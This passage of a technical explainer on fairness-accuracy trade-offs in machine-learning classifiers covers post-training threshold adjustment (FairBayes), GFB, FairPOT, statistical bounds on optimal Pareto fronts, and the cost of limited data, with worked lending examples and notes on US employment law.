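Blending is also harder when people belong to several groups. *InterCorrect* (2026) merges speech recognisers fine-tuned for separate demographic groups, and the merged system beat the base model without extra training data. But improvements for women and for older speakers may not carry over to older women, so the method adds corrections for selected pairs of groups.

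### Saving memory

Each objective needs its own end, stored as a full set of weights, so a bank with the four objectives listed earlier would need to store four sets. *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* (2024) proposes keeping one shared network and giving each task only a small adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product adjusts a layer's weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a full copy has a million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000. The adapters' small size limits how much the ends can differ, because each adapter can change the layer in only eight independent directions.

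## Would adjusting decision thresholds after training do as well?

A bank can get a range of trade-offs from one ordinary model, without a hypernetwork, a preference input or a second set of weights. It trains the model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, then sets a separate approval threshold for each group. Moving the thresholds changes the error rate and the demographic parity gap, and takes a fraction of a second. Adjusting thresholds this way is the most common form of post-processing. If the estimates were exactly right, no classifier could achieve a lower error rate at the same gap. In practice the estimates are imperfect, and the bank may not be allowed to treat the groups differently.

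### The best pair of thresholds

Write $q$ for the probability that an applicant repays, given everything the bank knows, including the applicant's group. A bank that cares only about errors approves everyone whose $q$ is above 1/2. Suppose this rule favours group 1, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two groups' shares of all applicants. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derive the classifier that makes the fewest errors for a given limit on the demographic parity gap. It approves an applicant when

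$$q > \frac12 + \frac{t}{2p_1} \ \text{ in group 1}, \qquad q > \frac12 - \frac{t}{2p_2} \ \text{ in group 2}$$

This rule is the fair Bayes-optimal classifier, and the single number $t$ sets the trade-off. At $t = 0$ both thresholds are 1/2. As $t$ rises, the bank becomes stricter with group 1 and more lenient with group 2, until the gap closes.

Suppose group 1 makes up 0.7 of applicants and group 2 makes up 0.3. With $t = 0.06$, the thresholds are

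$$\frac12 + \frac{0.06}{1.4} = 0.543 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac12 - \frac{0.06}{0.6} = 0.40$$

The threshold for the smaller group moves further because each decision there has a larger effect on the group's approval rate. Take 1,000 applicants, 700 from group 1 and 300 from group 2. The bank has two ways to narrow the gap a little more:

- It can refuse a group 1 applicant who is right at the threshold. That person would repay with probability 0.543, so the refusal adds 0.543 − 0.457 = 0.086 expected errors and narrows the gap by 1/700.
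- It can approve a group 2 applicant who is right at the threshold. That person would repay with probability 0.40, so the approval adds 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 expected errors and narrows the gap by 1/300.

Both add 60 expected errors per unit of gap removed, or 0.6 errors for each hundredth. If one added fewer, the bank could do more of it and less of the other, and make fewer errors with the same gap. The two rates must therefore be equal at the best thresholds. As a share of all applicants, the increase in errors is 0.06 per unit of gap removed, which is $t$.

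Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, obtain the same rule from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the test that detects the most real effects for a fixed rate of false alarms. Here accuracy corresponds to detections and the gap to false alarms. (One corollary in the paper gives the shift as $t/p$ instead of $t/(2p)$, which contradicts the paper's general formula.) They also prove that, for classifiers that may use the group, raising $t$ from zero to the value that closes the gap covers the whole true optimal front. Because that front is convex, each further reduction of 0.01 in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

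If many applicants have a $q$ exactly at the threshold, the bank may have to approve some of them at random to meet the limit. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) points out that there is generally more than one optimal way to treat these applicants.

The same reasoning gives thresholds for the equal opportunity gap. Approving someone affects that gap only if the person would repay, so the effect is proportional to $q$. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and would repay, the thresholds are

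$$\frac{\pi_1}{2\pi_1 - t} \ \text{ in group 1}, \qquad \frac{\pi_2}{2\pi_2 + t} \ \text{ in group 2}$$

Suppose 70 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 2 would repay, so $\pi_1 = 0.49$ and $\pi_2 = 0.12$. With $t = 0.06$, the thresholds are 0.533 and 0.40. A lender can therefore use the same estimated probabilities for regulators who limit different gaps.

### Estimating the thresholds with FairBayes

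Nobody knows the true $q$. FairBayes, the algorithm in the 2022 report by Zeng and colleagues, replaces it with an estimate:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, with the group among its inputs, and treat its score as $q$.
2. Estimate $p_1$ and $p_2$ by counting.
3. Measure the gap with both thresholds at 1/2. If it is within the user's limit, stop.
4. Otherwise, search for the value of $t$ closest to zero that brings the measured gap within the limit. The gap never rises as $t$ increases, so the search can halve the range of candidates at each step.

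The user enters a maximum gap instead of a weight. Only the first step involves training, and the bank does it once.

Zeng and colleagues first tested FairBayes on artificial data, for which they could calculate the true optimum. The groups had shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the true positive cases made up 70 and 40 per cent of them. These are averages over 100 simulations, each with 20,000 training examples:

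| Limit on the parity gap | Best possible accuracy | FairBayes accuracy | FairBayes gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 73.5% | 73.5% | 0.013 |
| 0.10 | 75.5% | 75.5% | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 77.2% | 77.0% | 0.199 |
| 0.30 | 78.2% | 78.1% | 0.299 |

FairBayes almost reached the optimum, but the test was close to a best case because Zeng and colleagues estimated the probabilities with logistic regression, which has exactly the right form for these data.

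On Adult, with groups defined by sex, FairBayes had test gaps of 0.003, 0.040, 0.078 and 0.116 for limits of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Its accuracy at the strictest limit was 83.2 per cent. Training with a smoothed version of the gap gave an accuracy of 84.0 per cent but a gap of 0.054, and adversarial training had lower accuracy and a larger gap than FairBayes. FairBayes produced 50 trade-offs in 67 seconds, while the smoothed-gap method took 1,415 seconds to produce ten and adversarial training took 2,279 seconds to produce ten.

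On Adult, FairBayes reached an error rate of 15.1 per cent with an equal opportunity gap of 0.010. The fairest setting of linear MOSEL, described earlier, had almost the same gap but an error rate of 21.1 per cent. The two experiments used different networks and data splits, so the six-point difference is only a rough guide, but it adds to the doubts about the thresholded baseline in the MOSEL experiments.

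In the 2024 paper, Zeng and colleagues also show how to build the thresholds into training. To imitate a threshold of 0.543, they weight each wrong approval by 0.543 and each wrong refusal by 0.457. The usual cut-off of 1/2 then gives the same decisions. However, each new value of $t$ requires another training run, so this version can't be adjusted after training.

### What happens when the scores are poor

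Errors in the scores mainly reduce accuracy. FairBayes measures the gap from the decisions themselves, so it can close the gap even if the scores are wrong, but it may add more errors than necessary. Suppose group 2 applicants with a score of 0.40 actually repay only 25 per cent of the time. Approving one of them then adds 0.50 expected errors instead of 0.20, which is 150 errors per unit of gap closed. Refusing more people in group 1 would add only 60 per unit, but the bank can't tell this from the scores.

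A model can also discard information that a later correction would need. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) prove in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that the damage can be severe when fairness is measured by equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

A numerical version of their example shows the problem. Suppose half of all applicants would repay. Group membership predicts the outcome correctly for 90 per cent of people, because most who repay are in group 1 and most who default are in group 2. A credit record predicts it correctly for 80 per cent, and among people with the same outcome, the record is unrelated to the group. The most accurate classifier ignores the record, approves everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 2, so it is wrong about 10 per cent of applicants.

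Now the bank tries to correct this classifier using only its decisions and each applicant's group. Everyone in a group received the same decision, so the correction can't tell them apart. To satisfy equalized odds, it must approve both groups at the same rate, which makes it wrong half the time. A classifier that used only the credit record would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of 20 per cent.

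The correction fails because the bank kept only the decisions. If it had kept the probabilities, it would have had these:

| | Good credit record | Bad credit record |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group 2 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 2 approve exactly the people with good records, which is the fair classifier the bank missed. Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge the exception that post-processing is optimal if the first model estimates the true probabilities without any restriction on its form. FairBayes uses probabilities, so this first example isn't evidence against it.

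In Woodworth and colleagues' second example, adjusting thresholds after training falls short because the model is restricted. If a linear model can use only one input, training selects group membership, the better predictor. The model then scores everyone in group 1 at 0.9 and everyone in group 2 at 0.1, and no thresholds can recover the information in the credit record. Real networks can use many inputs, but limited size, limited data or early stopping may cause a milder version of the same loss. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend accounting for fairness during training and correcting any remaining unfairness afterwards.

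### Decisions that depend on the group

The thresholds above require the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides. If it knows the group only for its training data, the best rule for demographic parity uses a guess. Let $g$ be the probability that an applicant belongs to group 1, judging by their other details, and let $q$ now be the probability of repayment judged by those details alone. According to Zeng and colleagues, the bank should approve the applicant when

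$$q > \frac12 + \frac{t}{2}\left(\frac{g}{p_1} - \frac{1-g}{p_2}\right)$$

With shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and $t = 0.06$, the threshold is 0.536 for an applicant with $g = 0.95$ and 0.429 for one with $g = 0.2$. If $g = 0.7$, the details give no information about the group, and the threshold is 1/2. A group 2 applicant whose details resemble those of group 1 is therefore held to a standard nearly as strict as group 1's.

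Group-specific thresholds can be illegal in US hiring and promotion. The U.S. Code's *Title 42* makes it unlawful for employers to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban through section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A US employer that scored candidates with such a test and then used FairBayes to set different cut-offs for men and women would violate this provision. The provision doesn't define an employment-related test, so it is less clear how it applies to a classifier that ranks CVs. It doesn't cover loans or bail, where other laws apply.

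The same part of the U.S. Code can also make an employer liable if a hiring practice affects one group more harshly, unless the employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An employer may thus have a legal reason to narrow the gap between groups but be barred from using separate cut-offs to do it. A network that applies one rule to everybody avoids separate cut-offs. But the law also forbids making race or sex a motivating factor in an employment practice, so training a network to narrow the gap isn't automatically lawful either.

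### Moving scores instead of thresholds

Some institutions use risk scores without a threshold. A hospital, for example, may treat the patients with the highest scores first. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores after training. It measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. To measure fairness, it compares how often positive cases in each group outscore negative cases in the other. If sick patients in group 1 outscore healthy patients in group 2 in 95 per cent of pairs, but sick patients in group 2 outscore healthy patients in group 1 in 80 per cent, the disparity is 0.15.

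Earlier methods moved both groups' scores to a common distribution, which could change them a lot. FairPOT leaves the advantaged group's scores unchanged and moves only a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's scores, starting with the highest. It moves them by optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another with as little total movement as possible. Raising the share gives more priority to fairness, and the share can be adjusted without retraining.

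Liu and colleagues report that FairPOT balances accuracy and fairness better than existing post-processing methods on artificial, public and clinical data. However, they measure disparity in ranking, so their results don't show how FairPOT would affect a demographic parity gap. In US hiring, FairPOT would face the same legal obstacle as group thresholds, because the law bans adjusting test scores by group as well as using different cut-offs.

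### Features that suit later threshold changes

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Maaya Sakata and Kazuto Fukuchi present Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), a method that combines training for fairness with thresholds that users can change afterwards. GFB uses the same threshold search as FairBayes but first trains the network to produce features that should reduce the accuracy lost when fairness is increased.

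The method rests on a formula for accuracy. Call the thresholds that close the gap completely the fairest thresholds. When the bank tolerates some gap, its current thresholds lie between these and 1/2. The accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{current}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{fairest}} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\,|2q-1| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{q \text{ lies between the current and fairest thresholds}\}\Big]$$

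The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all applicants, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for those whose $q$ lies between the two thresholds for their group and 0 otherwise. When the bank relaxes its limit, the decisions for the people between the thresholds switch from the less likely outcome to the more likely one, which raises each person's chance of a correct decision by $|2q-1|$. This gain grows with the distance of $q$ from 1/2, so it is largest near the fairest threshold. Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that training should concentrate people near that threshold.

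Suppose that in the earlier example the gap closes at $t = 0.14$, so the fairest thresholds are 0.6 for group 1 and 0.267 for group 2. The bank relaxes its limit and returns to 0.543 and 0.40. Of the 1,000 applicants, 35 in group 1 gain approval and 15 in group 2 lose it, which widens the gap by 0.10. The effect on accuracy depends on where these 50 people are:

| Probabilities of repaying, groups 1 and 2 | Expected correct decisions with no gap | Expected correct decisions with a gap of 0.10 |
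|---|---|---|
| 0.59 and 0.28, near the fairest thresholds | 18.6 | 31.5 |
| 0.55 and 0.39, near the current thresholds | 21.6 | 28.4 |

Concentrating people near the fairest thresholds almost doubles the gain, from 6.8 correct decisions to 12.9. But part of that gain comes from starting lower, which weakens the argument. In the table, the concentrated arrangement makes three fewer correct decisions when the gap is zero. The formula shows how quickly accuracy recovers as the limit loosens, but doesn't guarantee a better classifier at every limit. GFB therefore also has to keep the predictions accurate.

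It does this by splitting the network in two. The first part turns an applicant's details into features, and the second part turns the features into a score. Each part has its own objective:

1. The second part learns only to predict the outcome as accurately as possible from the current features.
2. The first part minimises a weighted sum of the prediction loss and a distance loss. The distance loss counts only applicants whose scores lie between the ordinary threshold and the fairest one, and measures how far they are from the fairest.

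$$\text{loss for the features} = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{distance}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{prediction}}$$

The developer fixes $\lambda$ before training, so it is not the user's trade-off setting. Training the second part only for prediction helps keep the scores close to real probabilities. Otherwise the network could reduce the distance loss by giving people scores that no longer matched their chance of repaying.

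The fairest thresholds depend on everyone's scores, so they change as the network learns. GFB recalculates them from each batch of data and uses a smooth surrogate for the gap to work out how they vary with the scores. The convergence proof for its optimiser assumes that the second part's problem is strongly convex, which Sakata and Fukuchi acknowledge is generally untrue in practice.

### GFB against four other methods

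Sakata and Fukuchi compared GFB with FairBayes, YOTO and two methods that train a new model for each trade-off, EPO and FairBiNN. EPO searches for a model on a requested ray. FairBiNN assigns some layers of a network to accuracy and others to fairness, and updates the two sets in turn. They measured every method's accuracy and demographic parity gap on test data at ten trade-off settings.

The tasks for Adult and COMPAS were the usual ones. In CelebA the classifiers predicted attractiveness, and in UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs, they predicted whether a person was at least 30. The groups were white and non-white defendants in COMPAS and men and women in the other three. These are average hypervolumes over five runs:

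| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.607 | 0.726 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 |

GFB led on CelebA and Adult, while FairBiNN led on UTKFace and COMPAS.

Dominated models don't affect hypervolume, although a user might select a setting that produces one. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore add a second score, inverted hypervolume, for which smaller is better. Its reference point is near the best corner, where accuracy is high and the gap is small. Each model spans a rectangle from that point to its own position, and the score is the area the rectangles cover together. Poor models add a large area because they are far from the reference point.

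With the corner at zero error and zero gap, the rectangles for the earlier models A (0.10, 0.20), B (0.16, 0.14) and C (0.20, 0.02) cover an area of 0.029. If one setting of the system also returns a model at (0.30, 0.20), the area rises to 0.060. The ordinary hypervolume doesn't change, because A dominates the new model. But inverted hypervolume also penalises variety. Model C alone would score 0.004, much better than all three together, even though it offers no choice. Inverted hypervolume is therefore useful only together with the ordinary hypervolume.

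| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.456 | 0.383 | 0.322 | 0.262 | 0.227 |
| UTKFace | 0.444 | 0.258 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.101 |
| Adult | 0.480 | 0.351 | 0.431 | 0.253 | 0.251 |
| COMPAS | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.366 | 0.172 | 0.140 |

GFB had the lowest average on every dataset. So although FairBiNN led in hypervolume on UTKFace and COMPAS, it also produced more poor models at other settings. Some of GFB's leads are weak, however. On Adult, it was almost tied with FairBayes. On CelebA, YOTO's average was worse because of a few bad runs, but its median was better than GFB's by 0.014.

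The clearest result in favor of thresholds comes from comparing plain FairBayes, an ordinary classifier with two movable thresholds, with YOTO, a network that takes the trade-off as an input. FairBayes had a higher hypervolume on all four datasets, by 0.07 to 0.14. Part of the difference may come from tuning. Sakata and Fukuchi selected the FairBayes and GFB models by hypervolume on validation data, but the YOTO model by its loss, because computing its hypervolume after every pass through the data would have taken too long. They also note that YOTO typically needs a network about twice as wide to match separately trained models.

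FairBayes and GFB used the same selection rule, so the comparison between them is fairer. The benefit of learning better features was large on CelebA (0.094) and small on Adult (0.016). On COMPAS it averaged 0.057, but the median across runs was only 0.002.

The extra training is modest. On CelebA, GFB took about 50 minutes and FairBayes took 30, and either could then switch to a new trade-off in about 0.05 seconds. Ten EPO models would take almost 13 hours.

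GFB is less flexible than FairBayes because it learns features suited to the fairest thresholds for one gap. A bank could still apply equal opportunity thresholds to a GFB model trained for demographic parity, but the features wouldn't suit them. GFB also doesn't yet handle equalized odds, more than two groups or more than two outcomes. It needs each applicant's group at decision time, so it doesn't solve the legal problem with group cut-offs.

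## How far are learned fronts from the true optimal front?

Hypervolume can rank two learned fronts, but it can't show whether the better one is close to the best possible. That requires the true optimal front, which depends on the whole population, and a bank has only a sample. Researchers have tried to put statistical bounds around the front, compute it directly, and work out how much accuracy is lost when the sample is limited, but they don't all measure distance to the same target.

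### Three meanings of the best trade-off

"The best possible trade-off" can refer to three different things:

- **All classifiers:** the front over every mathematically possible classifier, measured on the whole population.
- **One model class:** the front over a chosen class, such as logistic regressions or networks of a certain size, also measured on the whole population.
- **Limited data:** the closest that any training method can be relied on to come, given the records the bank has.

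Suppose a bank accepts a demographic parity gap of at most 0.02. At that gap, the lowest possible error rate is 0.15 over all classifiers, 0.16 for a large network and 0.18 for logistic regression. Trained on the bank's 1,000 records, the logistic regression has an error rate of 0.19 and the network 0.21. The logistic regression is within 0.01 of the best in its class but 0.04 above the best of all classifiers. The bank has too few records to find the best weights for the network. More records could lower the network's error rate by up to 0.05, but the logistic regression's by only 0.01.

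A good method can look poor if researchers compare it with a front that no classifier can reach. Taufiq and colleagues used a 2020 method by Kim, Chen and Talwalkar to plot two fronts for the Adult data. None of the fairness methods they tested reached either front, and one front was too optimistic to be informative. Neither front is guaranteed to be achievable, so the result doesn't show that the fairness methods were bad.

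### The smallest gap at a given accuracy

Taufiq and colleagues chose the second target, the best front within a model class $\mathcal{H}$. For each required accuracy $\psi$, they define

$$\tau^*(\psi) = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\ \text{gap}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{accuracy}(h) \ge \psi$$

with both quantities measured on the whole population. If no classifier in the class is accurate enough, $\tau^*(\psi)$ is 1. If the class contained only the earlier models A, B and C, $\tau^*(0.82)$ would be 0.14, the gap of model B. The curve never falls as $\psi$ rises, because a stricter requirement can only remove candidates.

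A sample can give a misleading picture of this curve. Taufiq and colleagues took 2,000 COMPAS cases not used in training, split them randomly into two halves, and tested the same model on each. The two curves differed, and at accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one looked clearly fairer than the other.

### How precisely a sample measures accuracy and fairness

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one. With $n$ held-out cases, the true accuracy is within $\delta$ of the measured accuracy with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where

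$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

For 2,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence, $\delta = \sqrt{3.69/4000} = 0.030$.

A fairness gap is harder to measure because each group's rate depends only on that group's members. Taufiq and colleagues describe two approaches. One computes an interval for each group and adds the two margins. The other pairs random members of the two groups and averages the differences between their decisions, so it can use only as many pairs as the smaller group has members. With 2,000 held-out cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives these margins at 95 per cent confidence:

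| Sizes of the two groups | Accuracy | Parity gap, separate intervals | Parity gap, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| 1,800 and 200 | 0.030 | 0.140 | 0.192 |
| 1,960 and 40 | 0.030 | 0.267 | 0.429 |

Pairing is slightly better for equal groups and much worse for unequal ones. The equal opportunity gap is even harder to estimate because it counts only people who would repay. If 70 per cent of the group of 1,800 and 40 per cent of the group of 200 would repay, separate intervals give a margin of 0.21.

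Hoeffding's inequality gives wide margins because it holds for every possible pattern of decisions. If the groups of 1,800 and 200 have approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.07 instead of 0.14, but the approximation is reliable only in large samples. Taufiq and colleagues tried four types of interval, and all except Hoeffding's were informative with as few as 500 cases on COMPAS and 1,000 on the other datasets.

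The bank may also not know which group most applicants belong to. It can guess the groups with another model, but the intervals became unreliable when the guesses were less than about 90 per cent accurate. Taufiq and colleagues correct for this with a small sample of people whose groups are known (50 in their tests). They use the sample to estimate the error in the gap between guessed groups, then widen the interval to account for it.

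### An upper bound from any model

Suppose the bank's model has a measured accuracy of 0.85 and a measured parity gap of 0.25, on groups of 1,800 and 200. With the separate intervals above, its true accuracy is at least 0.82 and its true gap at most 0.39. Each statement has 95 per cent confidence, so both are true with at least 90 per cent confidence. If they are, the class contains at least one classifier with these properties, namely the bank's own model. The smallest possible gap at an accuracy of 0.82 therefore can't exceed 0.39:

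$$\tau^*(0.82) \le 0.39$$

The bound is valid however badly the bank trained its model, though a poor model gives a high bound that isn't much use. An auditor can use the bound to criticise other models. If a rival model has a true accuracy of 0.82 and a true gap of 0.45, a better classifier almost certainly exists.

The guarantee covers one setting of the model at a time. If the bank wants 20 accuracy estimates to all hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, it has to divide the permitted 5 per cent risk among them, which raises the accuracy margin from 0.030 to 0.041.

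### Why the lower bound needs a guess

A lower bound would show that no permitted classifier can do much better. The bank's model can't establish this alone, because a gap of 0.25 might be the best possible or might be the result of bad training. Taufiq and colleagues therefore include the model's shortfall, $\Delta$, which is the difference between its gap and the smallest possible gap at the same accuracy:

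$$\Delta(h) = \text{gap}(h) - \tau^*(\text{accuracy}(h))$$

In the example, the model's true accuracy is at most 0.88 and its true gap at least 0.11, so the lower bound is

$$\tau^*(0.88) \ge 0.11 - \Delta(h)$$

The bound is 0.11 with no shortfall and 0.06 with a shortfall of 0.05. With a shortfall of 0.11 or more, it is uninformative. But the bank can't calculate the shortfall without knowing $\tau^*$, the curve it is trying to find.

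Taufiq and colleagues estimate the shortfall with two extra models. They apply this to YOTO, their single network that takes the trade-off setting as an input:

1. Train two ordinary models, each with a randomly chosen fixed weight on the fairness loss.
2. On held-out data, find the settings at which an extra model is at least as accurate as the single network and has a smaller gap.
3. Take the largest difference in gap as the shortfall, and lower the whole bound by that amount. If neither extra model is better, leave the bound unchanged.

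The extra models use the same surrogate loss and a similar design, so they may share the single network's weaknesses. If so, the estimated shortfall is too small and the lower bound too high. Taufiq and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks as training data increase, but only for a classifier that exactly minimises the gap on the training data at a required accuracy. A network trained on surrogate losses generally doesn't do this.

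The adjustment changed the lower bound on two of twelve curves, both for Adult. For equalized odds on Adult, 54 per cent of separately trained models were below the original lower bound and none were below the adjusted one. A shortfall is unsurprising because, for Adult and COMPAS, the single model was a logistic regression whose setting could only rescale and shift the final score. Changing the setting could not change how the model ranked applicants, except by reversing the whole order. The same limit applies to a MOSEL network that receives the preference only at its last layer.

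One published result for equalized odds on COMPAS may be wrong. A table lists 80 per cent of separately trained models as below the lower bound, even after an adjustment based on five extra models. If 80 per cent of such models beat the single model, five random examples would almost certainly have revealed it. The single model also did better than the others there, according to the accompanying text. Two columns of the table may have been swapped, in which case the figure would be 17 per cent.

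### How often other methods fell short

Taufiq and colleagues used the intervals to judge seven other methods on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and the Jigsaw toxic comments, with three fairness measures for each dataset. A result above the interval is suboptimal. The first column of figures below is their summary. The second is a plain average of their results for each dataset and measure. The third comes from a stricter test that also allows for sampling error in the method being judged.

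| Method | Suboptimal, published summary | Suboptimal, plain average | Suboptimal, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 46% | 20% |
| Randomised thresholds after training | 35% | 40% | 23% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33% | 53% | 25% |
| Constrained training by Agarwal and colleagues | 21% | 55% | 18% |
| Linear penalty | 14% | 24% | 11% |
| Kernel density estimate of the gap | 3% | 5% | 0% |
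| Separate models with a sigmoid penalty | 2% | 7% | 2% |
| Single network (YOTO) | 0% | – | – |

The single network needed about one-fortieth of the computing of the 40 separate models. Its zero in the last row is not evidence that it is optimal. Taufiq and colleagues built the intervals by adding margins around that network's measured curve, so the curve can't lie above the upper bound. The separately trained models also had an advantage, because they used the same sigmoid penalty as the single network and supplied the extra models for the lower bound.

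The figures for the other methods are more informative, because the upper bound is valid for any model. Many of their results were worse than what the single network had shown to be possible, but the size of the problem is uncertain. Taufiq and colleagues say the stricter test gave similar results, yet it cut the figure for adversarial training by more than half. The published summary also apparently weights some experiments more than others, and a plain average makes constrained training look much worse.

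The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For demographic parity, every adversarially trained model was suboptimal on Adult, but none was on COMPAS. For equal opportunity on Jigsaw, 53 per cent of the separately trained models were suboptimal, compared with none of the adversarially trained ones.

### A test with a known answer

A learned front can be compared with the true one on artificial data. Taufiq and colleagues gave each simulated person a single feature, distributed around 0 in one group and around 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They labeled people positive if the feature exceeded 0.5, then reversed a random tenth of the labels. They traced the true front by trying many thresholds on 500,000 people. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0 reduces accuracy from 0.90 to about 0.70 and the parity gap from 0.99 to 0.50.

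The single model was trained on 5,000 people, and the intervals were built from another 2,000. The model's curve closely matched the true one for all three fairness measures, and all four types of interval contained the true curve. The model's worst shortfall also shrank as the training set grew.

This supports the statistical method, but the problem was very easy because the model had one input and only had to learn how to move a threshold along it. The test therefore doesn't show how close a large network would come to the best front for photographs or text.

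### Computing the front without training a fair model

Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, aim for the best front over all classifiers. They start from fair representations, which are recoded versions of applicants' details that reveal little about group membership. Suppose each applicant gets a code, and $\mu_1(z)$ and $\mu_2(z)$ are the shares of the two groups that get code $z$. The unfairness of the representation is the total variation distance

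$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_z |\mu_1(z) - \mu_2(z)|$$

A classifier that sees only the codes can't have a parity gap larger than this.

There are endless ways to recode applicants, but two results narrow the search. People in the same group with the same chance of repaying can count as one type. There is also always an optimal representation in which each code combines at most one type from each group. Finding the front then becomes a problem of matching types between the two groups.

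Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of two groups. Strong applicants have a 0.9 chance of repaying, and weak ones have a 0.2 chance. Group 1 has 60 strong and 40 weak applicants, and group 2 has 40 strong and 60 weak. If the bank approves only the strong applicants, it expects 30 errors in 200 decisions, an error rate of 0.15, and its parity gap is 0.20. To remove the gap, it matches 40 strong applicants in each group and 40 weak applicants in each group. This leaves 20 strong applicants in group 1 and 20 weak ones in group 2, who must share a code. Their average chance of repaying is 0.55, so the bank approves them all and expects 18 errors among them instead of 6. The overall error rate rises to 0.21. If a gap of 0.10 is acceptable, only ten of these strong applicants and ten of the weak ones need to share a code, and the error rate is 0.18.

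On real data, the method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier for each group and calibrate it, so that about 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7 really are positive.
2. Sort each group's scores into a histogram.
3. For each permitted level of unfairness, find the matching between the two histograms that gives the fewest errors.

Kozdoba and colleagues compared their computed front with Fair Normalizing Flows, a method for learning fair representations, on datasets about health, crime and law students. The method made more errors than the computed front and did not cover the whole range of fairness levels. On Adult, COMPAS and law school admissions, they tested two common ways of making fair classifiers: FairGBM, which trains decision trees under fairness constraints, and a tool that sets group thresholds after training. Both were considerably less accurate than the computed front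 at the same parity gap, and neither produced a classifier with a gap above 0.2.

Ideal group thresholds, applied to the right probabilities, would reach the true front. Kozdoba and colleagues prove that, for error rate and parity gap, the front for representations is the same as the front for classifiers, so it must also be the front of the Bayes-optimal threshold rule described earlier. In the example, the bank could remove the gap just by approving 20 of the weak applicants in group 2. The group-threshold tool's poor results must therefore come from its choice of thresholds, its scores, or errors in the computed front.

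The computed front is itself an estimate. If the classifiers estimate a 0.95 chance of repaying for people whose true chance is 0.9, the calculated error rate for them is half the real one, and the front looks better than anyone can achieve. The front can also look worse than the true one, because the classifiers may miss useful information and the matching program guarantees the best solution only when the permitted gap is zero. Kozdoba and colleagues found that common fairness methods have room for improvement, but they didn't test any single model that covers all trade-offs, so their results don't show how far hypernetworks or preference-conditioned networks fall short.

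### What a limited sample costs

Even a perfect training method makes mistakes when it has few records. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, calculate how large this loss must be when one linear regression model serves two groups, red and blue. The user puts weight $\lambda$ on the red group's squared prediction error and $1-\lambda$ on the blue group's. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' errors, not a difference in approval rates.

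Suppose the formula has one coefficient $\beta$, whose best value is 0 for the red group and 1 for the blue group. Apart from unavoidable noise, the red group's error is $\beta^2$ and the blue group's is $(1-\beta)^2$. With equal weights, the best compromise is 0.5, and both errors are 0.25. If a small sample leads the developer to choose 0.6 instead, the red group's error rises to 0.36 and the blue group's falls to 0.16, but the average rises only to 0.26. The weighted average can therefore look almost optimal even when the two groups' errors are quite different from what the user intended.

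This happens because the best compromise minimizes the weighted average of the groups' losses, but a small change in the model can still raise or lower each group's own loss. In large samples, and under certain conditions on the data, a given group ends up better off than intended almost half the time. Fallah and colleagues also ran simulations in which they found the point on the true front closest to each estimated model. These points were systematically nearer the middle of the front than the requested trade-off, so a user who asks for an extreme trade-off may get a milder one.

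The loss depends on what the developer knows about the applicants. If the developer knows how their characteristics vary within each group, perhaps from a large set of applications without repayment records, the loss doesn't depend on how much the groups' best formulas differ. Fallah and colleagues prove that no other use of the same records can guarantee a smaller loss in this case. If the developer has to estimate this variation too, there is an extra loss that grows with the square of the difference between the groups' best formulas. They prove that no method can then improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor.

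The right mix of records also depends on whether the variation is known. If it is known, the groups are equally variable and noisy, and the user puts a weight of 0.7 on the red group, about 70 per cent of the records should come from that group. If the variation is unknown and the groups differ greatly, the shares should be closer to equal.

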